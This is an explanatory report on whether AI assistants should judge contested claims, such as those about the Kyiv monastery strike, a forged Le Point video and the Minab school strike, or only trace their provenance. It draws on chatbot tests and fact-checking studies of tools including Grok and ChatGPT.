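# Should AI assistants judge contested claims or only show where the claims come from?

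## What does it mean to ask whether a claim is disinformation?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term, covering false or misleading content whatever the intent. If someone doctors a photograph to fool people, a man who passes it on in good faith spreads misinformation but not disinformation. Fact-checkers and social networks have long sorted content this way, and people now also ask AI assistants to do it. They paste a headline about a war or an election into ChatGPT or Gemini and ask whether it is disinformation, or they type it into a search engine and read the AI-written summary at the top of the page.

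An *AI analyst* is an AI assistant that someone asks to assess a claim about the world. It can respond in two broad ways. Under a *verdict design*, it says whether the claim is true, false, misleading or disinformation. Under a *provenance-only design*, it shows who made the claim, how it spread and what evidence bears on it, without judging whether it is true. *Provenance* is the traceable origin and history of a claim, document, image or video. Which design serves people better depends partly on what they are asking, and "is this disinformation?" is a more complicated question than it looks.

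### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a claim is disinformation wants to know at least four things: whether the event happened as described, who first said it did, whether they knew the claim was false, and whether a state or an organised group is behind it.

Asking whether a claim is disinformation raises several questions, and each needs different evidence. Wreckage, photographs, records and witnesses can help establish what happened. Archived posts and timestamps can help show who made the claim first. What a speaker knew is harder to establish, because people seldom write down that they are lying. An investigator usually has to infer it from a forged logo, a leaked instruction, or the speaker's habit of repeating a claim after seeing it disproved. Payments, shared accounts and coordinated timing can reveal an organisation behind the claim. Investigators may answer some of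 these questions within hours and never answer others.

Checking a claim against the facts can show that it is false, but calling it disinformation also requires proof of what the speaker believed and wanted. State backing does not provide that proof, because governments also spread true claims and false ones that their officials believe.

Professional investigators treat these as separate findings. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judges that Matryoshka, a campaign targeting news media and fact-checkers, "probably" aims to discredit its targets while promoting content that serves Russian interests. It concludes without that qualifier that the campaign meets the criteria for foreign digital interference. Whether a state is behind an operation doesn't always have a simple answer either. VIGINUM's *Guerre en Ukraine Trois années d'opérations informationnelles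 russes* traces some operations to Russian state bodies and others to private contractors working for the Russian government. Since an agency with its own investigators hedges on motive, an AI analyst with little beyond the open web to go on should too.

### The Kyiv monastery

Early on 15 June 2026, during a mass Russian attack on Kyiv, the Dormition Cathedral caught fire in the Kyiv Pechersk Lavra, an eleventh-century monastery and UNESCO World Heritage site. Reuters, in *Russia says it did not strike Kyiv monastery* (2026), reported that Moscow denied hitting the cathedral, saying that its forces had been attacking military factories and that a US-made Patriot air-defence missile had done the damage. Bereziuk, in *SBU shows wreckage of Russian drone that attacked Kyiv Pechersk Lavra*, reported that several dozen anonymous Telegram channels pushed the air-defence story. Other accounts alleged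 that Ukraine had staged the strike, citing two pictures of photographers waiting on nearby rooftops. Paternoster and Thomas (2026), in *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged*, found that both files contained the invisible watermark that OpenAI's image generator adds to its output. The pictures also showed the cathedral's brown roof as green.

The physical evidence points to a Russian drone. In Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shows wreckage of ‘Geran’ drone used by russia*, investigators describe fuselage and engine fragments of a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed drone, at the chapel where it struck at 01:50. They traced markings on the fragments to a manufacturing zone inside Russia. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, adds that eyewitnesses confirmed a direct hit. The wreckage evidence comes from a party to the war, and a careful answer would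 mention that. But it agrees with the witnesses and with a raid on the city that Moscow acknowledged, while the rival stories contradict each other, as Okunev (2026) pointed out in *The Russian strike on the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra*. One blames a stray Patriot missile, which would make the strike an accident, while another alleges that photographers were posted on a roof the day before, which would mean it was planned. The evidence establishes that Russia damaged the monastery.

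Whether Russia aimed at the cathedral is still open. *Russian drone strike on Kyiv's Caves Monastery was deliberate* (Konyk, 2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts infer from the drone's route and trajectory that it did, but a same-day commentary in the National Security Journal considered an accident more likely. It is also unproven that the officials who blamed a Patriot knew the claim was false. They were well placed to know, but a spokesman can repeat in good faith what a commander told him. The state's involvement in the claim is clear, because Russia's Defence Ministry blamed Western-supplied missiles in its own name.

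*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test that the US radio network NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. One question about this case was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", a *false-premise question*, which takes a false claim for granted and asks for something further. Google's Gemini replied that the claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign aimed at deflecting blame". The reply presents the claim as false, Russian in origin, part of an organised campaign and meant to deflect blame, all with the same confidence. It may well be right on all four points, but the evidence for the motive is much thinner than the evidence for the drone.

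Another image from that night, of the cathedral in flames, shows how easily the questions are confused. Many Ukrainian outlets republished it. The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* reports that OpenAI's detection tools found a watermark in this image too, so it is probably wholly or partly synthetic, although the fire was real. A spokesman for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine was the first to share it publicly. He said someone had sent it to him, but he could not remember who, and he had no idea AI might have made it. Pro-Kremlin accounts circulated the same image that day, claiming it was the work of the rooftop photographers. Facebook then put "false information" labels on posts about the attack, including posts with authentic photographs. Its owner, Meta, later blamed a technical error and removed the labels.

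A user who shows that picture to an AI analyst and asks "is this fake?" could be asking about the image or the fire, and the answers differ. Some people exploit this confusion. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime who cited AI-altered protest photographs as evidence that the protests themselves were staged.

### The Le Point video

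On 10 April 2026, pro-Russian Telegram channels with more than 550,000 readers between them began spreading a story that one in three Ukrainian soldiers sent to France for treatment in 2025 had refused to go home, and that more than 20,000 were now staying there illegally. The channels attributed the story to an investigation by the French news magazine Le Point, and some attached a video with the magazine's logo.

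Le Point had not published the video or the investigation attributed to it. Gwara Media's *Debunking Russian fakes. No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn't desert* (2026) found neither on the magazine's website or social media accounts. The video's captions were in English, but Le Point writes its captions in French. A hospital in the footage was in Latvia. The video also used a clip of Nathalie Arthaud, the spokesperson of a French far-left party, but in the original she was criticising Donald Trump and did not mention Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine's health ministry told Gwara that France had treated 239 Ukrainian patients in four years, including civilians. The ministry has an interest in that number, but anyone can check whether the video and investigation appear on Le Point's own pages.

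Here the forgery is good evidence of the maker's intent, because whoever put Le Point's logo and a set of video credits on a film the magazine never made knew that the attribution was false. The Telegram channels and the Russian and Belarusian outlets that repeated the story may also have known, or may not have checked.

The Le Point video is disinformation by an unknown author. NewsGuard's *Ukrainian Women Refugees Are Falsely Accused of Spiking French Divorce Rates* attributes at least 63 videos and images that impersonate reliable media to Matryoshka, and StopFake has documented a separate fake Le Point video about 70,000 French mercenaries in Ukraine. The resemblance is only a lead for investigators. The Patriot story, by contrast, has a known author, but outsiders can only infer that author's state of mind.

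Provenance can also mislead in this case. An answer that traced the story only as far as the logo would name Le Point as the source, and so lend a fabrication the reputation of a real magazine. The problem is worse early on, because Gwara published its check two weeks after the video appeared, and someone who searched in the first days may have found little except the outlets repeating the story. A *data void* is a topic on which so few reliable pages exist that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

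### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 schoolchildren and over a dozen teachers. Other counts are lower, such as the figure of about 120 children in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

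The US military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. By mid-July, members of Congress were demanding the results, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that the findings had been nearly finished for months and that the Pentagon would hold them until after the 3 November elections. Newsweek found that they were still unreleased on 26 November.

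In the meantime, the public has only second-hand accounts. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the US knew within hours that its own military was responsible. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and hardly neutral, but its account of American responsibility matches what US outlets have reported. The cause is less certain. Press accounts that Newsweek describes, citing US officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but nothing published so far shows how much each mattered.

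Suppose someone asks an AI analyst whether it is disinformation that an AI system caused the strike. The analyst can say that a strike hit the school and that reporting attributes it to the US. It cannot soundly call the claim about the cause true or false, still less disinformation, since someone who repeats a mistaken explanation today may be making an honest error. The analyst should practice *abstention*, which means declining to give a verdict because the evidence, or the model's confidence, is too weak. But it should not keep abstaining just because no government has published its findings, since any ministry could then postpone an unwelcome verdict by withholding its report.

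### From a list of links to a one-word verdict

Several designs fall between giving users links and calling a claim false. The table shows five, with made-up answers to the question "Did Ukraine damage the Kyiv monastery?"

| Design | What the reader gets | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | Pages to read, without a summary | Links to Reuters, the Security Service of Ukraine and StopFake |
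| Traced history | Who made the claim, when, and how it spread | "Russia blamed a Patriot missile on 15 June. Dozens of Telegram channels spread similar claims." |
| Arguments for and against | The evidence on each side, unweighed | "For: Moscow's statement. Against: drone wreckage, eyewitnesses." |
| Probability | A number for how likely the claim is | "About 2% likely to be true." |
| One-word verdict | A label | "False." |

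The boundary between the two designs lies between listing arguments and giving a probability, because a list of arguments can stop short of judging a claim, while a probability is already a graded judgement. Listing arguments for and against a claim risks *false balance*, the presentation of two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A probability is useful only with good *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. For example, about 80% of the claims an analyst rates as 80% likely should turn out to be true.

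Abstention can look like a provenance-only answer, and on Minab the two might be worded almost identically. But on the monastery, an analyst that abstains when the evidence is weak would still say that Russia hit the cathedral, while a provenance-only analyst would not, however much wreckage was found.

The basic case for verdicts is that they answer the reader's question in a few seconds. Someone who asks whether Ukraine hit the monastery would otherwise have to compare official statements from two warring governments, look into drone parts and read Telegram posts in Russian, and few people have the time or the languages. When the evidence is as one-sided as it is here, an analyst that leaves out the conclusion withholds the most useful thing it has. The obvious danger is *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A reader who came for a quick verdict is unlikely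 to check it.

Showing where a claim comes from leaves the judgement with readers and lets them examine the evidence, including evidence that the analyst has misread. A Google spokesperson made this argument when NPR marked some of the company's answers as failures, saying that many had offered "useful context and links for people to learn more for themselves". Defenders also argue that an answer without a verdict is politically more neutral. Asmolov goes further and proposes that AI systems set out competing interpretations of a conflict instead of ruling on it, partly because authoritarian states have learned to use fact-checking for their own ends. He denies that this makes all claims equally valid, and he calls the idea exploratory and largely untested. His answers would separate verifiable claims from contested interpretations and their underlying assumptions. That division is sensible,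 but deciding that the drone belongs under verified fact and the motive under interpretation is itself a kind of verdict.

Much of the hope for provenance depends on *discernment*, a person's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Researchers have to test it on both kinds, because someone who disbelieves everything would seem discerning if tested only on false claims. That person would correctly reject the Le Point video, but would also refuse to believe that the cathedral burned.

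## How do AI assistants answer such questions now?

Chatbots mostly give verdicts, at least on claims that fact-checkers have already examined. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI). The questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, asking about each once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). A reply counted as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the premise directly, then analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so they gave verdicts at least that often.

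This scoring fails every answer that only shows where a claim comes from. NPR would have coded a reply as "muddled" if it correctly traced a story to a Russian website but left readers to draw their own conclusion. The test also covered only false claims that had already been fact-checked, so it gives little evidence of how the same chatbots handle an open question such as the cause of the Minab strike.

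### What the reader sees

Every chatbot in the test rejected the idea that Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv monastery, and so did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. Answers to other questions took different forms. When asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts" and did not come from publicly audited data. Saying where the numbers came from gives the reader good reason to distrust them without calling them false, which seems right for a count that nobody has audited.

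Meta AI also began its answer to the question about Ukrainian soldiers in France with the claim's source, but it credited the forgery to the real magazine. "The claim comes from a report by French magazine Le Point in 2025," it wrote. It didn't mention until its sixth paragraph, under the title "Context & caveats", that it could find no official French or Ukrainian confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they do much good below a long stretch of repeated disinformation.

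Anthropic's spokesperson described something that sounds closer to a hedged summary, in which Claude notes "when claims are disputed" and when a source has a particular viewpoint. Microsoft puts more weight on links. It says its AI services ground their responses in search results and that it encourages people to review the sources. But on the monastery, Claude and Copilot both gave a verdict, as did Grok.

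The summaries above search results are less predictable, partly because they don't always appear. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the false story most of the time. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo's fell between the two on both counts. When no summary appears, the user gets the links-only design. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That removes the error, but users must then judge the story themselves, and they aren't told why there is no summary.

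Users can move an answer from one design towards the other with a follow-up request. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and the sources again and summarise them. He finds the second answer is usually better. The default design therefore matters most for people who don't follow up.

### Asking Grok in public

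Most of these exchanges are private, but on X a user can tag Grok in a thread and get an answer that anyone there can read. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from March to May 2025, Grok's first twelve weeks in X's threads. About 80% of the prompts responded to something another user had posted. The largest group (37%) asked for information, such as "Who is in this picture?", and another 18% asked Grok to verify something, typically with "Is this true?". In 12.5% of cases the user wanted Grok to join a debate, for example by saying who was right. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges and war in 9.5%. These shares are approximate, because a language model sorted the exchanges and did not always agree with two research assistants who checked a sample.

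"Is this true?" invites a one-word verdict, and someone who tags Grok in the middle of an argument may want a ruling more than a list of sources. One prompt in the collection was "Define woke for this idiot", although harassment made up only 0.4% of the total. Debates accounted for 18.6% of prompts from people who came back to Grok, compared with 10.3% from people who used it once. But 77% of users prompted it only once, and in those first weeks many were probably trying it out.

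Grok responds much faster than Community Notes, the system in which volunteers write short corrections to posts on X. X publishes a note once contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. The first helpful note arrived a median of 21 hours after the post. People asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appeared, and Grok usually replied within three minutes. About 95% of the posts that people asked Grok about never received a note, even an unpublished one, so Grok's answer may have been the only check in many of those threads. The median reply had only 44 views and no likes. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public correction, although a few replies spread widely and the median does not reflect their reach.

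### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. When NPR asked about the test, OpenAI pointed to an instruction in the document for the assistant to focus on evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". The version of 27 October 2025 contains the same instruction, which OpenAI (2025) applied to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant was generally to set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

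Who hit the monastery is a factual question, so the first rule should apply. But OpenAI had another rule for topics with several perspectives, under which the assistant was to give the strongest arguments for each position and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of ...". The Patriot story has little evidence behind it, but many people in Russia may believe it, and OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts.

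Two other passages lean towards verdicts. OpenAI wanted the assistant to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", where no valid opposing view exists, but not to try to persuade the user. OpenAI also described refusing to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda". In its example, a user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square. A reply about the square's monuments and national celebrations breaks the rule even if every sentence is accurate, because it evades the point of the question. An answer that only shows where the claims about the monastery come from is more informative, but it could be criticised for a milder form of the same evasion.

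OpenAI told the assistant to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it was quoting someone or citing a specific source. The word "disinformation" includes a judgement about intent, so ChatGPT would follow this rule better by reporting that VIGINUM or NewsGuard uses the word than by applying it unprompted. OpenAI also preferred ordinary phrases such as "I think" to percentages unless the user or developer asked for numbers, so by default ChatGPT should not give the probabilities that some designers favour.

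On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model should still approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This is hardly a change, because the 2025 version already required an explicit instruction to override the objective default. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

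The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but ChatGPT may behave differently. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Developers also have a good deal of freedom. In one of the 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI wanted the model to comply, even though the user might not know about the instruction. An app built on OpenAI's models can therefore take sides where ChatGPT would not.

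### Where the other makers draw the line

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly describes the character the company wants the model to have. OpenAI's Spec, by Mowshowitz's account, instead consists of principles and rules of action. The two companies take similar positions on contested claims. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and by default to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't welcome the answer. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason well for themselves, which could favour showing more of the evidence but doesn't rule out stating a conclusion.

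Under Google's public guidelines, the Gemini app should give several points of view on political subjects unless the user requests a particular one. This rule is sensible for a question such as whether Ukraine should give up territory, but less helpful for a question about who fired a drone, which has political consequences but a factual answer. Gemini evidently treated the monastery question as factual.

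The companies differ more over official sources. OpenAI refers to "reliable sources" but does not say in that passage whether a defence ministry is a reliable source on its own strikes. Anthropic expects Claude to be willing to disagree with experts when the evidence warrants it. xAI, the maker of Grok, went furthest. In May 2025 it began publishing Grok's system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. In the prompt for replies on X, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

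### Minab under these rules

Whether an AI system caused the Minab strike is still an open question. Three rules in OpenAI's 2025 Spec apply to this question, and each supports a different answer. The answers in the table are made up.

| Rule | Answer that follows it |
|---|---|
| On factual questions, emphasise the best-supported position | "Probably in part. Officials have told reporters that over-reliance on AI contributed." |
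| Describe significant views in proportion to their support | "Press accounts citing officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI." |
| Express uncertainty when evidence is lacking | "I don't know. The Pentagon has not published its findings." |

The first answer gives a cautious verdict, the second only shows where the claim comes from, and the third abstains. ChatGPT could give any of them and plausibly be following the Spec.

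In the 2025 version, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But a ranking isn't enough to determine when to abstain, because that depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. If a hedged wrong answer does as much harm as a hedged right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the wrong answer does three times that much harm, the threshold rises to 75%. OpenAI told the model to take more care when the stakes are high, but left it to judge how much better or worse each outcome is.

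The 2026 revision relies even more on that judgement. One of its aims is for models to handle situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Its new emphasis on human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", could support either design. A clear conclusion may help people understand what happened, and a list of sources may help them decide for themselves. Worked examples could settle which design to use, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. A case like Minab, where officials have talked to reporters but the government has published nothing, would be a useful addition.

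Rules about official sources don't settle it either. An analyst that doesn't wait for the Pentagon has to rely on press accounts, which come from officials who may be protecting themselves or shifting blame to a machine. xAI's 2025 prompt gave Grok reason to treat both the Pentagon and the newspapers reporting what its officials say with caution. If Grok discounted both, it would have little left except Iranian state media and posts on X.

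## How accurate are AI verdicts and the sources behind them?

AI assistants reject well-documented foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. Evidence on ordinary social media posts, some true and some false, is older and less encouraging. Assistants do worst on new claims that no fact-checker has examined. The pages they cite are mostly credible, but between one in nine and one in four of the assistants' statements have no support in those pages.

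### Fifteen false stories

The best recent evidence on verdicts is a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which six chatbots debunked 15 false stories about three-quarters of the time. All the stories had appeared since December 2025. NewsGuard manually put 30 questions to each chatbot, with web access, and collected 180 replies. A reply counted as "muddled" if it met only some of NPR's conditions for a debunk, and as a "complete fail" if it met none. NPR judged the gist and central facts of each reply but did not check every sentence.

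Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, said that if three-quarters of a class got such an assignment right with an ordinary search engine, "you would be ecstatic".

NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. For this comparison, it counted only the worst failures. An AI tool failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

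This measure is lenient towards search engines. A results page passed even if it had one sceptical link and nine credulous ones, although someone who opened only the top result might never have seen the sceptical one. For such a reader, the chatbots' lead is probably larger than NPR's comparison suggests, and the summaries may be no worse than the links below them.

The test is too small to rank the chatbots. A chatbot that debunked the claims in 75% of its 30 questions would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and more because the questions come in pairs about the same story. NPR also asked every question in English, so the results may not carry over to other languages. It cites a study in *Nature* in which researchers got more favourable answers about China's government when they asked in Chinese.

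A more serious limitation is that all 15 stories were false. An assistant that rejected every claim, with a line or two of accurate reasoning, would have scored 100%. It would also reject true claims, such as the claim that a strike hit the school in Minab.

### What people ask about on X

People often doubt things that are true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok "is this true?" or something similar. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Some of those verdicts are surely wrong, but a second AI system, Perplexity, judged almost the same share true in a sample of the posts. Professional fact-checkers, who choose very different material, rated only 8% of claims true in an archive of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations.

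An assistant that always answered "false" would therefore be right every time in NPR's test and about half the time on X. To find out how often Grok is right on the posts people ask about, someone has to independently check a sample of those posts.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. Some of these requests weren't serious. Indicator's *Grok is this true* notes that people also tag Grok as a joke, and in Wack and Warren's later sample, a language model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question.

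Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 of the posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The gap between the bots and the fact-checkers was statistically significant.

The bots' percentages understate their accuracy, because fact-checkers disagree among themselves and even a perfect analyst would often disagree with them. Suppose there were three possible ratings (true, false and something in between) and that everyone's mistakes were independent and evenly spread. Agreement of 64% between fact-checkers would then mean that each was right about 79% of the time, and a perfect analyst would agree with any one of them only that often. On the same assumptions, Grok was right about 65% of the time and Perplexity about 69%. These figures are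 rough because real mistakes don't fit the assumptions exactly. For example, a difficult post can mislead everyone at once.

The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6% of those posts, one rated them true and the other rated them false, so at least one of the bots was wrong.

Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its API, the interface for software developers, did better than the bot on X. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Some of the bot's errors may therefore come from how X deployed the model, such as the instructions it was given or how much it searched before replying. Wack and Warren describe a September 2026 revision of the paper in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the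 time. By that measure Grok-3 was about as good as another professional, but the standard is loose because the professionals disagreed with each other so often.

Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true for Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same pattern, so the ratings alone are not evidence that the bots are biased.

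The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in similar studies. When participants knew which AI had produced the fact-check, their responses to Grok, but not to Perplexity, divided along party lines.

### Judging a claim or looking up the answer

An assistant can reach a correct verdict by weighing evidence or by finding and repeating an existing fact-check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much accuracy depends on the second method. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's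 six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it didn't have enough information. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each label, they calculated *precision* (*P*), the share of claims given that label that were labeled correctly, and *recall* (*R*), the share of claims that should have had that label that the model identified. They combined the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and averaged the results over the six labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 at best.

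Standard models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so the weakest did no better than guessing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did not always score higher, and when they did, the average gain was 0.06. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35. Search lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page.

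DeVerna and colleagues got the most dependable gains by giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which more than tripled the average score and raised GPT-4o's to 0.90. They conclude that models can match evidence to the right label but mainly lack access to the right evidence.

But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the six summaries given to the model included the one for the claim being checked. A model could therefore do very well by copying the verdict. The experiment shows that models can recognise a relevant fact-check and repeat its result, which is useful but easier than weighing evidence. Copying may also explain much of the gain from web search, because 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict.

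When assistants depend this heavily on existing fact-checks, readers lose little if an assistant shows only the sources and gives no verdict. A link to PolitiFact's article, with a line about who wrote it, would give them most of the information the model had.

### Before the fact-checkers arrive

People tend to ask about a post before there is anything to look up. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that eventually displayed a Community Note, only 55 had one before a user first asked Grok about the post. Grok replied to requests after a median of 59 seconds.

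Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, questioned chatbots about false claims and fake content before and after it published its own checks. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal fallings-out. Several models repeated misinformation both times, and a published fact-check helps only if the assistant finds it and relies on it.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025) describes a similar, earlier case. It reports that before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of a wrecked Tel Aviv airport as real in 31% of its replies about it, and that Grok became more accurate once it could cite the note.

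During the 2026 war on Iran, Grok could often draw on a local fact-checker. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* examines Grok replies that mention Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. Grok mentioned it three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day, when the war began, and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total had reached 560 mentions in 17 languages.

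The Minab school was the most frequent subject. Some posts claimed that genuine footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, while others blamed a misfired Iranian missile. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated the finding to users who asked. People who doubted the footage in these threads were wrong, so an assistant that habitually answered "fake" would have reinforced their mistake.

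ASL19 looked only at replies that mention Factnameh, which are likely to be among Grok's better ones, so its figures don't measure Grok's overall accuracy. It acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, from March 2026, describes Grok spreading falsehoods about the same war.

Fact-checks can be hard for an assistant to find even after they are published. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Language is less of a barrier than it used to be. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. But a working paper by Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, found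 that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as in a data void.

### Why the figures differ

The three main tests of verdicts produced very different scores, partly because they asked for different things.

| Test | Claims | What counted as right | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | Recent propaganda, all false and already debunked | A clear and accurate rejection | Six chatbots, July 2026 | About 75% |
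| Renault and colleagues | Posts that users questioned on X | The same rating as a human fact-checker | Grok and Perplexity bots, 2025 | 54.5% and 57.7% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | PolitiFact's archive, 2007–2024 | The same one of six labels as PolitiFact | 15 models, early 2025 or older | Macro F1 of 0.1–0.3 from memory, up to 0.90 with PolitiFact's summaries |

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how fine the labels are. DeVerna and colleagues recount a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo, who tested an early OpenAI model on PolitiFact claims. The model was right nearly 70% of the time when the researchers merged the labels into true and false. With all six labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated "True" to 47% on those rated "Mostly True". The first figure is the relevant one for a user who wants to know whether a politician made something up. Careful people often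 disagree about whether a claim is "Mostly True" or "Half True".

Bobek and colleagues mention that early result, which they give as 69%, shortly before Grok's 54%. The two figures don't show that Grok was less accurate than the much older model, because they come from different tests. The older model made a two-way choice on claims that PolitiFact had selected, while Grok rated whatever X users questioned, on which the human experts often disagreed.

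The age of the event matters too. Many of the older claims PolitiFact checked, and its articles about them, may be in the models' training data. NPR's stories were months old at most, but NewsGuard had already debunked them. Posts on X are often only hours old when someone questions them.

Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, but these tests can't show by how much because they used different claims and different models. NPR's higher figure probably reflects both a year of progress and an easier set of questions. It is the best available estimate of how accurate current chatbots are on propaganda that fact-checkers have already addressed. For ordinary posts on X, the closest available estimate comes from an older bot that seems to have been wrong about a third of the time.

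### Which sources assistants cite

An answer that only shows where a claim comes from gives no verdict, but it can still cite bad sources or misreport good ones. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They asked the assistants about 100 debunked claims on health, climate change, US politics, local affairs and the war in Ukraine, wording each claim six ways. Three wordings presented the user as wanting to check the claim, and three as already believing it.

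The researchers rated the cited websites mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. They then split each reply into individual factual statements and had a language model check each one against the pages the assistant cited.
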